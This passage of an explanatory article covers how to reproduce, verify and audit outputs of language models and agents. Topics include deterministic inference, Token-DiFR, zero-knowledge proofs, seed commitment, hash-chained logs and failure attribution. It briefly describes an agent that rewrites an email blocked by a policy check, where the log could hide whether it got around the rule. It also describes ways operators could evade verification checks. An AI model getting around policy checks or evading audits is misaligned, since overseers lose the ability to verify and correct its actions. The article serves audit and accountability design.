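The guarantee holds only for one fixed set-up. A server that handles four requests at a time in the morning and eight in the afternoon may give different answers to the same prompt, though each answer is repeatable at its own batch size. Padding also adds unnecessary computation when prompts vary widely in length, and it increased the running time for one group of requests by 43 percent. Qi and colleagues have not tested mixture-of-experts models, in which the text of other requests in the batch could affect the protected request in other ways.

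### Recording the conditions instead

All these methods change how the server runs. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead tested vLLM and another common program without any special settings. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when five things stayed fixed: the chip model, the software versions, the format of the compressed weights and the kernel that unpacks them, the way the network was divided among chips, and the batch size.

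Different A100 cards rented from two companies gave identical results. An H100 and an H200, which share the same arithmetic circuits, also matched each other, but an A100 and an H100 did not. One minor update to NVIDIA's software made no difference, while a larger one shifted the network's internal values by 1 to 5 percent. The number of other requests in the batch affected the results, but their content never did.

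The exception was a group of models with weights compressed to small integers. Cankaya traced the variation to a kernel that uses atomic additions when it unpacks the weights. Qwen3-8B repeated its output exactly with one unpacking kernel but varied with another. Logging settings cannot make the second kernel repeatable, because nothing records the order in which the cores finished.

Qi and colleagues found another exception. On an H100 processing one request at a time, greedy decoding with NVIDIA's default attention library gave different answers on repeated runs. At the 280th token, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest step BF16 allows at that size, and the two candidate tokens swapped rank. The variation disappeared when they switched the library off, but they did not establish the cause. Thinking Machines' claim that a typical model's computation repeats exactly on a given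 batch is therefore a good default assumption, but operators should still test it.

Of Cankaya's five conditions, four normally stay the same for weeks and need recording only when they change. The fifth, batch size, changes often because a server continually regroups its requests as some finish and others arrive. C might write its first token alongside 11 other requests and its next alongside 14. Each token takes one forward pass, or run through the network, so the missing information is one whole number per pass. For a 400-token paragraph, that is 400 numbers, which take up less than a kilobyte.

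With the batch sizes, a reviewer who reruns C should get exactly the same paragraph, so any difference shows that the record is wrong or incomplete. Without them, the bank can blame a difference on the server being busy that day, even if it had quietly swapped the model.

Many servers read new prompts and generate tokens for older requests in the same pass. Their logs have to be longer, because they must include the length of every request in the batch and the stage it had reached. Cankaya's alternative is to record whole batches, but on a shared server that would mean keeping other customers' text with the applicant's. Batch-invariant kernels make the log of batch sizes unnecessary.

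A reviewer might also lack the original chip. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. The program copies the order of every sum and the chips' approximations of functions such as exponentials. Cankaya measured these approximations by feeding a real chip every possible 32-bit input. For one attention block of a small Qwen model processing 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate values matched the chip's. A full pass through the model's 36 layers also matched on shorter texts.

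The imitation failed on the H100 for a 100-token text. NVIDIA's library switched to a proprietary kernel, and 38 percent of the values in one step differed. The imitation also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or other manufacturers' chips. It is far too slow for everyday use but fast enough to check a sample of decisions. With it, a bank would not need to keep obsolete chips running in case an old decision is disputed.

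### What commercial services promise

A customer of a hosted model cannot choose its kernels or see its batch sizes, and has to rely on what the provider offers. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, as of 2024 OpenAI let customers set a seed but promised only "mostly consistent" results, and warned that identical requests might give slightly different outputs over time. OpenAI also provided a "system fingerprint", a code that helps customers notice changes behind an unchanged model name. This helps with tracing, but it does not keep the batch size constant from one token to the next.

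None of the commercial services in Suzuki's tests of October 2026 repeated its output for every prompt. Operators mostly confine deterministic modes to debugging and verification. Gond and colleagues suggest the reason may be that these modes run more slowly and take more engineering work. A bank that must be able to rerun C exactly therefore has a strong reason to use an open model on chips it controls.

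### Whether determinism hides uncertainty

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues that determinism is harmful as the normal way to run and test language models, though it accepts determinism for debugging and regression tests. A language model computes a distribution over possible answers, and always returning the same one hides the rest. Developers may then overrate the model's reliability, and safety testers may miss a dangerous answer that appears once in a thousand runs.

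Joshi and colleagues tested 17 models on four language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. They reworded the test questions without changing the right answers, then divided each model's accuracy on the reworded questions by its accuracy on the originals, once using a single greedy answer and once using a majority vote over ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7. For Claude, the ratio was between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding and between 0.85 and 0.91 with voting. The ratio was also higher with voting for most of the other models.

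This is a good argument for sampling several answers, but not against repeatable computation, because the experiment compared one answer with ten and did not compare ordinary kernels with batch-invariant ones. With batch-invariant kernels and a separate logged seed for each of the ten samples, every rerun would produce the same vote, and the gain would remain.

The bank can also make single decisions reproducible by giving each application a fresh random seed and storing it. C still denies about 60 percent of applications like this one, as its probabilities imply, and the bank can replay any of those decisions. The software has to tie the random numbers to the request, because a draw from a generator shared by the whole batch could depend on which other requests were in the queue. According to Gond and colleagues, SGLang does this by computing Gumbel noise from the request's seed with a fixed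 formula. vLLM's own example of its batch-invariant mode uses a seed and a temperature of 0.7.

Using the same seed for every applicant would make each decision repeatable, but the frequencies of approval and denial would be wrong. Gond and colleagues remark that many developers set the seed to 42 out of habit. If C used the same seed for every file and reached its verdict after the same number of tokens, every applicant would get the same draw. With a draw of 0.37, C would deny everyone whose probability of denial was above 0.37, so applicants with a 0.6 probability of denial would lose their 40 percent chance of approval.

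The objection is stronger against greedy decoding. At temperature zero, C would issue the same denial to an applicant whose probability of denial was 0.6 as to one whose probability was 0.99. To tell the two cases apart, the bank would have to store the probabilities as well as the verdict, or run C several more times with different seeds.

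## Checking a past output without repeating it exactly

A regulator checking one of C's decisions may not have the bank's chips, and a rerun on another type of chip could reach a different verdict because of rounding. The verdict could also differ because the bank had swapped in a cheaper model. To tell these causes apart, the regulator can test whether the claimed model, settings and random numbers would have produced the text on file.

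### Scoring one token at a time

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind called Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". The verifier needs the model's weights, the full prompt, the settings and the seed. It feeds the prompt and the claimed output through the model together and gets the logits for every position in one pass, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating the text. Each position's logits depend on the claimed text before it, so a disagreement at one token does not disrupt the comparison at the next.

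The verifier then recreates the Gumbel noise from the seed, adds it to the logits as the sampler did, and finds the token that should have won. The score is the margin by which that token beats the claimed one:

margin = (*z*(v) + *T* × *g*(v)) − (*z*(c) + *T* × *g*(c))

Here *v* is the verifier's token, *c* is the claimed token, *z* is a logit, *g* is the noise and *T* is the temperature. If the two tokens are the same, the margin is zero. Karvonen and colleagues cap the margin so that a few extreme values do not dominate an average.

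In the earlier run, noise of 0.1 for "deny" and 0.9 for "approve" led C to approve the loan. Suppose the regulator's chip rounds differently and gives logits of 0.40 and 0.01 instead of the bank's 0.405 and 0. Adding the same noise gives totals of 0.50 and 0.91. "Approve" still has the higher total, so the margin is 0. If the bank's file showed "deny" instead, the margin would be 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41.

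Honest rounding can also cause a mismatch, but usually a much smaller one. If the noise for "approve" had been 0.50, the bank's totals would have been 0.505 and 0.50, and C would have denied the loan. The regulator would have calculated 0.50 and 0.51 and expected an approval, by a margin of only 0.01.

To set the threshold, the verifier runs the claimed model honestly on several acceptable set-ups, averages the margins over batches of tokens, and chooses a value that very few of those averages exceed. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, only about one token in 1,000 from honest runs had a margin above 0.15. A margin of 0.41 on a verdict would therefore be suspicious, though one token is not enough to prove a substitution.

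Some decoders draw a single number for each token, as C did when it drew 0.37. Karvonen and colleagues give a version of the test for these decoders too. It scores how well the drawn number fits the range that belongs to the claimed token.

### How much text the test needs

The experiments used three open models and 2,000 prompts, and varied the chips and serving software to simulate honest variation. In most of the honest set-ups, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. The match rate alone is a poor test because, at most positions, one candidate token is much more likely than the others. Even with the wrong seed, between 76 and 85 percent of tokens matched.

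The margins separate honest runs from faulty ones much better. The table gives AUC values for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the operator did wrong | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
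| Used another seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.9776 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Stored the attention entries in 8 bits | 0.8317 | 0.9218 | 0.9786 | 1.0000 |
| Set the temperature to 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5284 | 0.5561 | 0.6235 | 0.7688 |

Storing weights in fewer bits, called quantisation, saves memory and money but slightly changes the model. The test detects 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, less than the length of C's paragraph, with a score of 0.9993 across all thresholds. When Karvonen and colleagues counted only thresholds with fewer than 1 percent false alarms, the score fell to 0.977, and the test needed 1,000 tokens to reach 1.

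Under the same limit, the small temperature change was undetectable even with 10,000 tokens. This was partly because the verifier allowed for several kinds of chip, which widened the range of margins that counted as honest. When the verifier and operator used the same chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

The averages are also poor at detecting a single altered verdict. A margin of 0.41 on one token adds only 0.001 to the average over 400 tokens, whereas 4-bit weights produced averages of 0.04 to 0.05. An auditor of C would have to check the verdict token separately and accept a less certain answer.

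For models with public weights, customers can run a simpler version of this check today. At temperature zero there is no noise to recreate, so they only check whether the provider chose the highest-scoring token each time. Karvonen and colleagues tried this in November 2025 on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. Two companies' results were consistent with the number formats they advertised. The other three diverged more, but at least two of them used an older prompt template, so the divergence may reflect a different set-up rather than a worse model. A dishonest provider could also pass the check by running the proper model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all others.

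Only the provider of a closed model, or an auditor with the provider's cooperation, can run the test. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers have neither the weights nor the sampling seed, and often lack part of the context, such as hidden instructions.

### Fingerprints and frequency tests

*DiFR* also introduces Activation-DiFR, which needs no seed. While the model generates text, the operator records some of its activations, the internal values it computes on the way to the logits. Each token has thousands of these, so the operator multiplies them by a random matrix shared with the verifier and keeps only the handful of resulting numbers as a fingerprint. The verifier runs the model over the same text, computes a fingerprint in the same way and measures the distance between the two.

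Activations carry far more detail than a choice of token, and two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. But a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because the model can process any text. A bank employee could write a denial, run the real model over it and record matching fingerprints. Token-DiFR would probably expose the forgery, since a person's wording would rarely match the tokens that the sampling noise selects.

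Distribution tests use only the service's outputs and compare how often different outputs occur. Karvonen and colleagues describe two such tests. Gao and colleagues' test compares a set of answers from the service with a set from a trusted copy of the model. Zhu and colleagues' test takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then checks where the service's answer ranks among the trusted copy's answers to the same prompt. If the service and the trusted copy use the same model, every rank should be equally likely.

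Both tests work without a seed but need many samples, and Zhu and colleagues could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals. Such tests check distributional reproduction. They could show that C now denies files like the applicant's more often than it should, but not whether C produced a particular denial last March.

A cheating operator may also be able to match a summary statistic such as cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the chosen tokens are under the claimed model. Output from a 4-bit model normally has a slightly higher cross-entropy than it should. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered a 4-bit model's temperature until its average cross-entropy matched the original model's, detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance, but Token-DiFR still worked.

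### A fault that lasted for weeks

These checks can also catch unintentional errors. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed faults in its serving software that had gone undetected for weeks. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one fault kept the most likely tokens from being sampled. Users also saw Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts, and obvious syntax errors in code.

Activation fingerprints would probably have missed the sampling fault, because a model can compute correct activations and logits before other software picks the wrong token. Token-DiFR tests that last step. If a token leads the runner-up by five points and the software drops it, the verifier will still select it nearly every time, usually by a margin of several points over the token the software picked.

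Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault related to, but not the same as, Anthropic's by replacing 1 percent of normal draws with a random choice among the top 2 or top 32 tokens. Token-DiFR detected both versions on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary average did not detect the top-2 version, but an average that counted only the very largest margins detected it within 10,000 tokens. That is about 25 paragraphs of C's length, so a company that sampled its own traffic could have found such a fault quickly.

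### Proving the whole computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove, without revealing the weights, that a model produced an output. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short code that matches only those weights, and then expresses each step of the calculation as equations between whole numbers. The operator constructs the proof by answering random challenges about these equations.

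Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main tools. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum, and a method called sumcheck checks a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds. A sum of about a million terms therefore takes 20 rounds, and an operator who lies about the total will almost certainly fail one of the challenges. For functions such as exponentials, the operator proves that every input-output pair used appears in an agreed table.

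The obstacle has been the time a proof takes. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a 2025 system by Chen and colleagues took about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for a model with 7 billion weights. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, or about 23 milliseconds per token. The whole sequence cost about 6.4 cents to prove.

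Some of this drop comes from counting differently. An older system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues treat this as the time for one output token, since generating each token takes a pass, and conclude that a 2,000-token answer would need 18 days. Xia and colleagues divide the same 803 seconds by 2,048 and get 0.39 seconds per token. They list systems ranging from about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token and warn that the figures are not directly comparable. Solberg's sequence was also almost entirely prompt, with 16 generated tokens.

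Even so, six cents adds little to the cost of a loan decision. The proof covers every generated token, including the sampling, and an auditor can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core. The bigger drawback is that the bank must serve a special version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. For the 32-billion-weight model, this version's top token matched the ordinary model's at 86.3 percent of positions.

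Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. By Solberg's account, it processes about 111 tokens a second, but by default each proof checks only one generated token, and it does not check sampling.

Song avoids the special arithmetic and lets the provider run its ordinary software. The proof checks a random sample of the computation against rounding limits. This can expose a provider who routinely uses a cheaper model. But under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass, so it could change C's one-word verdict without being detected.

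### Random audits and deposits

Proving only a few answers is another way to reduce the computation. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an auditor poses as an ordinary customer, receives an answer, and only then asks for a proof. The server has already committed to the logits it used, so it cannot replace them afterwards. The proof measures how far those logits were from the ones the claimed model gives in high-precision arithmetic.

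In honest runs of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the resulting probabilities differed by more than 0.1 at 0.017 percent of positions. The share was 1.7 percent when the server used 8-bit arithmetic and 11 percent when it substituted a smaller model.

Guo and colleagues set the threshold to give fewer than one false alarm in 100,000, so a single audit rarely detects an 8-bit answer. Across their tests, they caught between 1.3 and 10.3 percent of them. Repeated audits make detection more likely. If a server cheats on one request in ten and an audit catches 1 percent of those, each audit has a 0.1 percent chance of detecting cheating, and about 3,000 audits have a 95 percent chance of detecting it at least once.

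Preparing for the audits slowed the server by 1 percent or less. However, the experiments used an enclave, a sealed-off area of a processor, in place of the cryptographic proof, so the audits required trusting the chip's maker. The scheme could protect a bank that buys C from an outside provider, but it would do little for an applicant disputing a single denial.

EigenAI instead deters false answers with a financial penalty. The operator puts down a deposit and publishes an encrypted record of each answer. Anyone can challenge an answer for a limited period, and a committee then reruns the request in enclaves and compares the outputs byte for byte. If fewer than two thirds of the committee confirm the answer, the operator loses the deposit. With a $10,000 deposit, giving a false answer to earn $100 loses the operator money on average once the chance of a successful challenge exceeds about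 1 percent.

This depends on bit-exact recomputation. In *EigenAI*, the company's own paper, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) report that all 10,000 test runs on H100 chips matched. Like Cankaya, they found no match between an A100 and an H100, so the committee needs the same type of chip as the operator. If an applicant complained after the challenge period ended, the deposit would no longer be at stake.

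Verifiers with matching equipment can save time by repeating only part of an answer. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, gave a model the prompt and most of a 792-token answer and had it regenerate the last 50 tokens. This took 2.59 seconds, compared with 32.13 seconds for the whole answer. Their method assumes that the regenerated part will always match on identical equipment. That assumption needs testing, because a model's calculations can round differently when it reads text in one pass than when it generates the text token by token. LLM-42 has to correct for this difference.

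### Who chooses the random numbers

All these checks can pass even if the bank has rigged the outcome. C denies the applicant with probability 0.6, so a bank that wants a denial can try seeds until one produces it. The bank has a 94 percent chance of getting a denial within three tries. The stored decision then replays perfectly, every margin is zero, and a proof of the computation is valid. Song says that FlashProve-Next does not prevent this kind of redrawing by the provider.

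The bank can rule out redrawing by committing to its seed before it knows the application. It runs the seed through a hash function, which turns any data into a short code, and publishes the code. If the seed is long and random, nobody can recover it from the code, and the bank cannot later find another seed that gives the same code.

That is not quite enough, because the bank still knows its own seed. An employee could tell a friend which application slot has a favorable seed, or reword the instructions until the committed seed gives the desired verdict. Letting the customer choose the seed, as Alves and colleagues do, would instead let applicants manipulate the verdict if C were an open model and its instructions were known. They could try seeds at home and submit one that led to approval.

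The safest arrangement combines numbers from both sides. In a toy version for C, each side picks a whole number from 0 to 99:

1. Before applications open, the bank picks 81 and publishes its hash. It also commits to the model version, the instructions and the settings.
2. The applicant submits the file together with a random number, 56. The bank can no longer change 81, and the applicant does not know it.
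3. The bank adds the numbers and keeps the last two digits. The sum is 137, which gives 37 and therefore a draw of 0.37. "Deny" covers everything below 0.6, so C denies the loan.
4. The bank reveals 81. The applicant hashes it, compares the result with the published code, and repeats the addition.

If either side picks its number at random and independently of the other's, every total from 0 to 99 is equally likely. In practice the numbers must be much longer, because anyone could hash all 100 possibilities and discover the 81. The combined number would also seed the generator for C's whole paragraph, not just the verdict. The rules must cover the case where a bank dislikes the total and refuses to reveal its number, for example by treating a refusal as an approval.

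A public randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers on a fixed schedule, can take the applicant's place. NIST runs one that issues a signed, time-stamped number every minute. The bank has to say beforehand which minute's number it will use, such as the first after the application closes. Otherwise, it could choose among the numbers after seeing them.

The US diversity visa lottery shows why a fair draw matters. It offers about 50,000 visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. In 2011 the State Department cancelled the results after finding that a programming error had taken about 90 percent of the winners from the first two days of a month-long entry period. About 22,000 people had already learned they had won.

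In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues use the lottery to argue that publishing a program's source code would not make a draw accountable. Even if the code were flawless, an outsider who read it could not know whether officials had run it once or rerun it until a favoured applicant won. They propose that the government commit to the program beforehand, use randomness it cannot manipulate, and give entrants zero-knowledge proofs that the announced procedure produced their results. Entrants could then check the draw without seeing one another's personal data.

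### A verified decision can still be wrong

Committing to a program does not correct its errors. The State Department could have committed to its faulty lottery software. If the bank committed to instructions with a mistyped debt limit, C's denial would still pass every check. It would also pass if the late payment on file belonged to someone else, because a proof does not test whether the file is accurate.

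A valid proof can establish the probability of 0.6 and the draw of 0.37, but not what in the file led to the 0.6. To find that reason, someone has to change the inputs and run C again, and all these checks keep the inputs fixed.

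## What must be recorded to reconstruct a decision

Someone can investigate C's denial by changing one input and running C again only if the bank has kept everything that went into the first run. The checks on past outputs also need these records, because nobody can recreate the sampling noise without the seed. Most of this information exists only on the day of the decision, so the bank has to store it then.

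### The record for a single decision

The table lists the minimum the bank should store about the example application. A dash means the system has nothing to store in that field.

| Field | System A | System B | System C | Reproduction lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input after preprocessing | Debt ratio of 43, no unpaid default | The numbers that enter the network | The file as text | All three levels |
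| Rule or model version | The rules, including the limit of 40 | The weights | The weights, and the program that cuts text into tokens | All three levels |
| Prompt | – | – | The lending instructions, word for word | All three levels |
| Retrieved documents | – | – | Any passages a search tool added | All three levels |
| Settings | – | The threshold of 0.5 | The temperature and other decoding settings | Same-decision for B, all three levels for C |
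| Seed | – | – | The seed and the number of draws already used | Bitwise and same-decision |
| Batch size | – | One number | One number per token | Bitwise, and same-decision in close cases |
| Software and hardware | Version of the rule program | Chip, libraries and number format | Chip, libraries and number format | Bitwise, and same-decision in close cases |
| Output | "Deny", second rule | 0.5001, "deny" | The paragraph, "deny", and the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 | None, but nobody can check a rerun |
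| Human action | Who reviewed or changed the verdict | Who reviewed or changed the verdict | Who reviewed or changed the verdict | None, but the final decision may differ from the output |

The bank should store the input the model received as well as the original application form, because software usually processes the form before the model gets it. If B's software counts late payments in the past 24 months, a rerun a year later could find none, because the applicant's one late payment is now too old to count. An auditor may want the original form to check whether the software counted correctly.

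The bank must keep the model's weights, because a version number or a hash of the weights only identifies the model and can't be used to rerun it. One copy is enough for all the decisions the model made. If the server uses batch-invariant kernels, the bank doesn't need to record the batch size, because it doesn't affect the rounding.

### From one call to many steps

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It can search a database, send an email or pay a refund, then choose its next action based on the result. Hydari and Iqbal describe this as a loop. Each round starts from a state made up of the user's goal, the conversation so far, anything retrieved or remembered, the available tools, and the condition of the outside world. The software turns part of the state into text for the model. A parser, a program that extracts instructions from text, then turns the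 model's output into an action. A tool carries out the action, and the result becomes part of the next round's state.

C goes through this loop once and uses no tools after it starts writing. An agent may go through it fifty times, so its final output is a small part of what happened.

The next table follows Hydari and Iqbal's list of the layers where variation can enter, but gives tools and the environment separate rows.

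| Layer | What can vary | What makes a replay possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The next token | The state of the random number generator |
| Serving | The logits | Batch sizes and the versions of the model and software |
| Context | The text that reaches the model | The exact text, with retrieved passages, memory and the list of tools |
| Parsing | The action extracted from the output | The parser's version, its checks, and the timing of retries and timeouts |
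| Tools | The result of an action | The recorded result |
| Environment | Web pages, databases, files, clocks and people | A snapshot, or a stand-in that returns recorded answers |

### A refund that depends on one token

In Hydari and Iqbal's running example, a customer asks a support agent for a refund. To simplify the arithmetic, they give the agent four possible next tokens, each standing for a whole action. At temperature 1, the probabilities are about 0.637 for looking up the order (logit 2.5), 0.202 for escalating the case to a person (logit 1.35), 0.142 for asking a question (logit 1.0) and 0.019 for refusing (logit −1.0). In real software, an action's name usually takes several tokens, and two runs diverge at the first token that differs.

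Suppose the generator supplies 0.30, which is below 0.637, so the agent looks up the order. The database shows that the parcel arrived damaged eight days ago and that no refund has been made, and the agent pays the customer $80. With a draw of 0.70, between 0.637 and 0.839, the agent would instead have passed the case to a person, and the customer would have waited in a queue.

Two months later an auditor restores the weights, the context and the seed. The draw is 0.30 again, and the agent looks up the order again. But the database now shows the $80 refund, so the agent refuses to pay. The seed fixes only the numbers that the program's random number generator produces, not the contents of an external database or web page.

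Record-and-replay solves this problem. During the original run, the software saves every tool call and its result. During the replay, it intercepts each call, checks that it matches the saved one, and returns the saved result. The agent again receives the entry for a damaged parcel with no refund and again decides to pay. The replay software never contacts the payment system, so it cannot pay the customer a second time, as a replay with live tools could.

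Saved results cover only the calls that the agent made. If the auditor changes a sentence in the customer's message to see what difference it makes, the agent may look up something whose result was not saved. For that kind of test, the auditor needs a working copy of the database as it was on the day of the decision.

A copy of a system's state can run and still be incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, restored them, and let a fixed script, with no language model involved, continue from each one. The restored snapshots matched the saved ones byte for byte and ran with the same seed as the original. Yet 9 of the 24 continued differently from the original run when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and 20 did so when tools failed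 20 percent of the time.

The original run had used some of its random numbers before the snapshot, and the restored copies did not resume from the same position in the stream. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved that position, all 24 matched. C has the same problem because its verdict came after a 400-token paragraph and used the 401st draw. An auditor who restarts C at the end of the paragraph with only the seed would give it the first draw instead.

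This fault is easy to miss. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 cases, so comparing replays with one another would not have revealed it. The final grade was also the same every time. Replays therefore have to match the original run's log at each step.

### One missing field

A long log can still omit what an auditor needs to know. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those entries, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent found a way around the rule.

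Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the system complied, no matter how many entries there are. For example, if a person must approve any refund above $50 but the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether an $80 refund broke the rule.

The survey concludes that an audit needs a usable account of each action, the context around it, the fields the rules refer to, the chain of people and programs responsible, and protection against tampering. No system surveyed fully provided all of these, and tamper protection was among the rarest.

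### Making changes to the log visible

An employee who can edit the log can make a bad decision look like a good one. With an append-only log, ordinary users can add entries but not change old ones, though whoever runs the database may still be able to change them. A hash chain makes those changes visible too, because each entry's hash depends on the entry itself and on the previous hash.

In a toy version, the chain starts with the code 0. We compute each entry's code by multiplying the previous code by 3, adding the number in the entry, and keeping the last two digits.

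| Entry | Content | Previous code | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt ratio: 43 | 0 | 0 × 3 + 43 = 43 | 43 |
| 2 | Random draw, in hundredths: 37 | 43 | 43 × 3 + 37 = 166 | 66 |
| 3 | Verdict: 1, for "deny" | 66 | 66 × 3 + 1 = 199 | 99 |

If someone later changes the debt ratio to 45, the first code should also be 45, which doesn't match the stored 43. Replacing the stored code with 45 changes the second code to 72 and the third to 17. Anyone who noted the original final code, 99, can tell that the log has changed. A real chain uses a hash function such as SHA-256 instead of this arithmetic.

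Without the outside copy of the final code, the employee could recalculate the whole chain and leave no trace. Deleting entry 3 would be even easier, since entries 1 and 2 would still form a valid chain. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) say in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but the chain alone cannot confirm this for the most recent entries. Their stronger designs add digital signatures or register the log with an outside time-stamping service, and regular registration would solve this problem. None of these measures can detect an entry that was false when it was first recorded.

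Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library that lets the programs that train, deploy and run a model send entries to one shared log. Every entry has a time, an actor, an event type and identifiers for the model, data and deployment. People also add entries, such as an approval to release a model or a waiver of a normal control, and give their reasons.

In one scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a customer follows the advice of a bank's mortgage assistant, and the bank's underwriters later judge the recommended mortgage unsuitable. From the log, investigators could establish which version of the assistant was running, which prompt template and decoding settings it used, and who had approved it. They would still have to find out why it gave that advice because, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, a log gives the order of events but not their causes.

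Their library would not be enough to replay C either, because it records each request's text only as a hash and, optionally, a short preview. The hash can verify a copy of the prompt but cannot recover the prompt if nobody kept a copy. Nian and colleagues add that the library is designed to track a model's lifecycle, not an agent's steps, such as tool calls, retries and handovers to other agents.

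Detailed logging need not slow an agent noticeably. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against the rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of them. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The 8.3 milliseconds include the rule check, so logging alone should take less time.

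### Finding the step that went wrong

Even with a complete log, an investigator still has to find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces *Who&When*, a benchmark for this task built from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the decisive error in each log, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best automatic method identified the right agent 53.5 percent of the time but the right step only 14.2 percent of the time.

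That was close to the accuracy of picking steps at random, which *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured at 16.4 percent on the benchmark's shorter logs and 5.8 percent on its longer ones.

Scores have since risen a good deal. The highest is from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), whose method found the exact step in 52.7 percent of the 184 logs. A language model maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

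A newer method, *CoLFA* (2026), reached 46.7 percent on the same logs when given the correct answers to the tasks. Its best score was 23.6 percent on LongRCA, a benchmark whose logs average 156 steps. Current models also do fairly well without a special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the faulty step, and it was right on 50.8 percent of short logs and 35.7 percent of long ones.

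Reported scores are much higher on *Who&When Pro*, a successor whose makers planted one error in each of 12,326 runs. Deng and colleagues reached 80.3 percent on 300 of its logs, and Jin and colleagues reached 91.4 percent after training on other logs from the same set. Planted errors may be easier to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that cues in that benchmark let a predictor that never compares steps with each other match or beat GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Results on the original benchmark also need to be read with care. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that one of its first methods, rerun with a small model, did no better than a rule based only on a step's position.

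Pakhomov and Nijkamp's deeper objection is that a decisive error is defined by what would have happened after a correction, yet most methods only read the log. Reading the log cannot distinguish a step that caused the failure from one that merely occurred in a failed run. To test the verdict on step 16, someone has to restore the system as it was just before that step, put *Demon Slayer* back in the list, and let the agents continue, several times if they sample their outputs. A few methods run such tests, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported how closely its restored state matched the original. For an agent whose failures matter, this is a good reason to store restorable snapshots alongside the text.

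### Retired models, private data and unread logs

Even with a perfect record, the bank cannot replay a decision once the provider retires the model behind C, though it can still read the record. A silent update is worse in one respect, because the old model name still works but a rerun uses a different system. A dated version name reduces this risk, but the provider may still change the software or chips that run the model.

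Some providers keep the weights of old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A preserved model may not be available to customers, so a bank would need a contract that lets an auditor run the old version on request. With an open model, the bank can keep its own copy. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is little storage for a record that covers every decision the model made.

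The record of each decision is also small if the bank is selective about what it stores. C's file, prompt and paragraph are a few pages of text, and the seed and batch sizes add almost nothing. Storing every logit for a 400-token paragraph would take 80 megabytes, given a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per logit, whereas storing the probabilities of the two verdicts adds only two numbers. For agents, tool results take up most of the space, since they may include whole web pages and documents.

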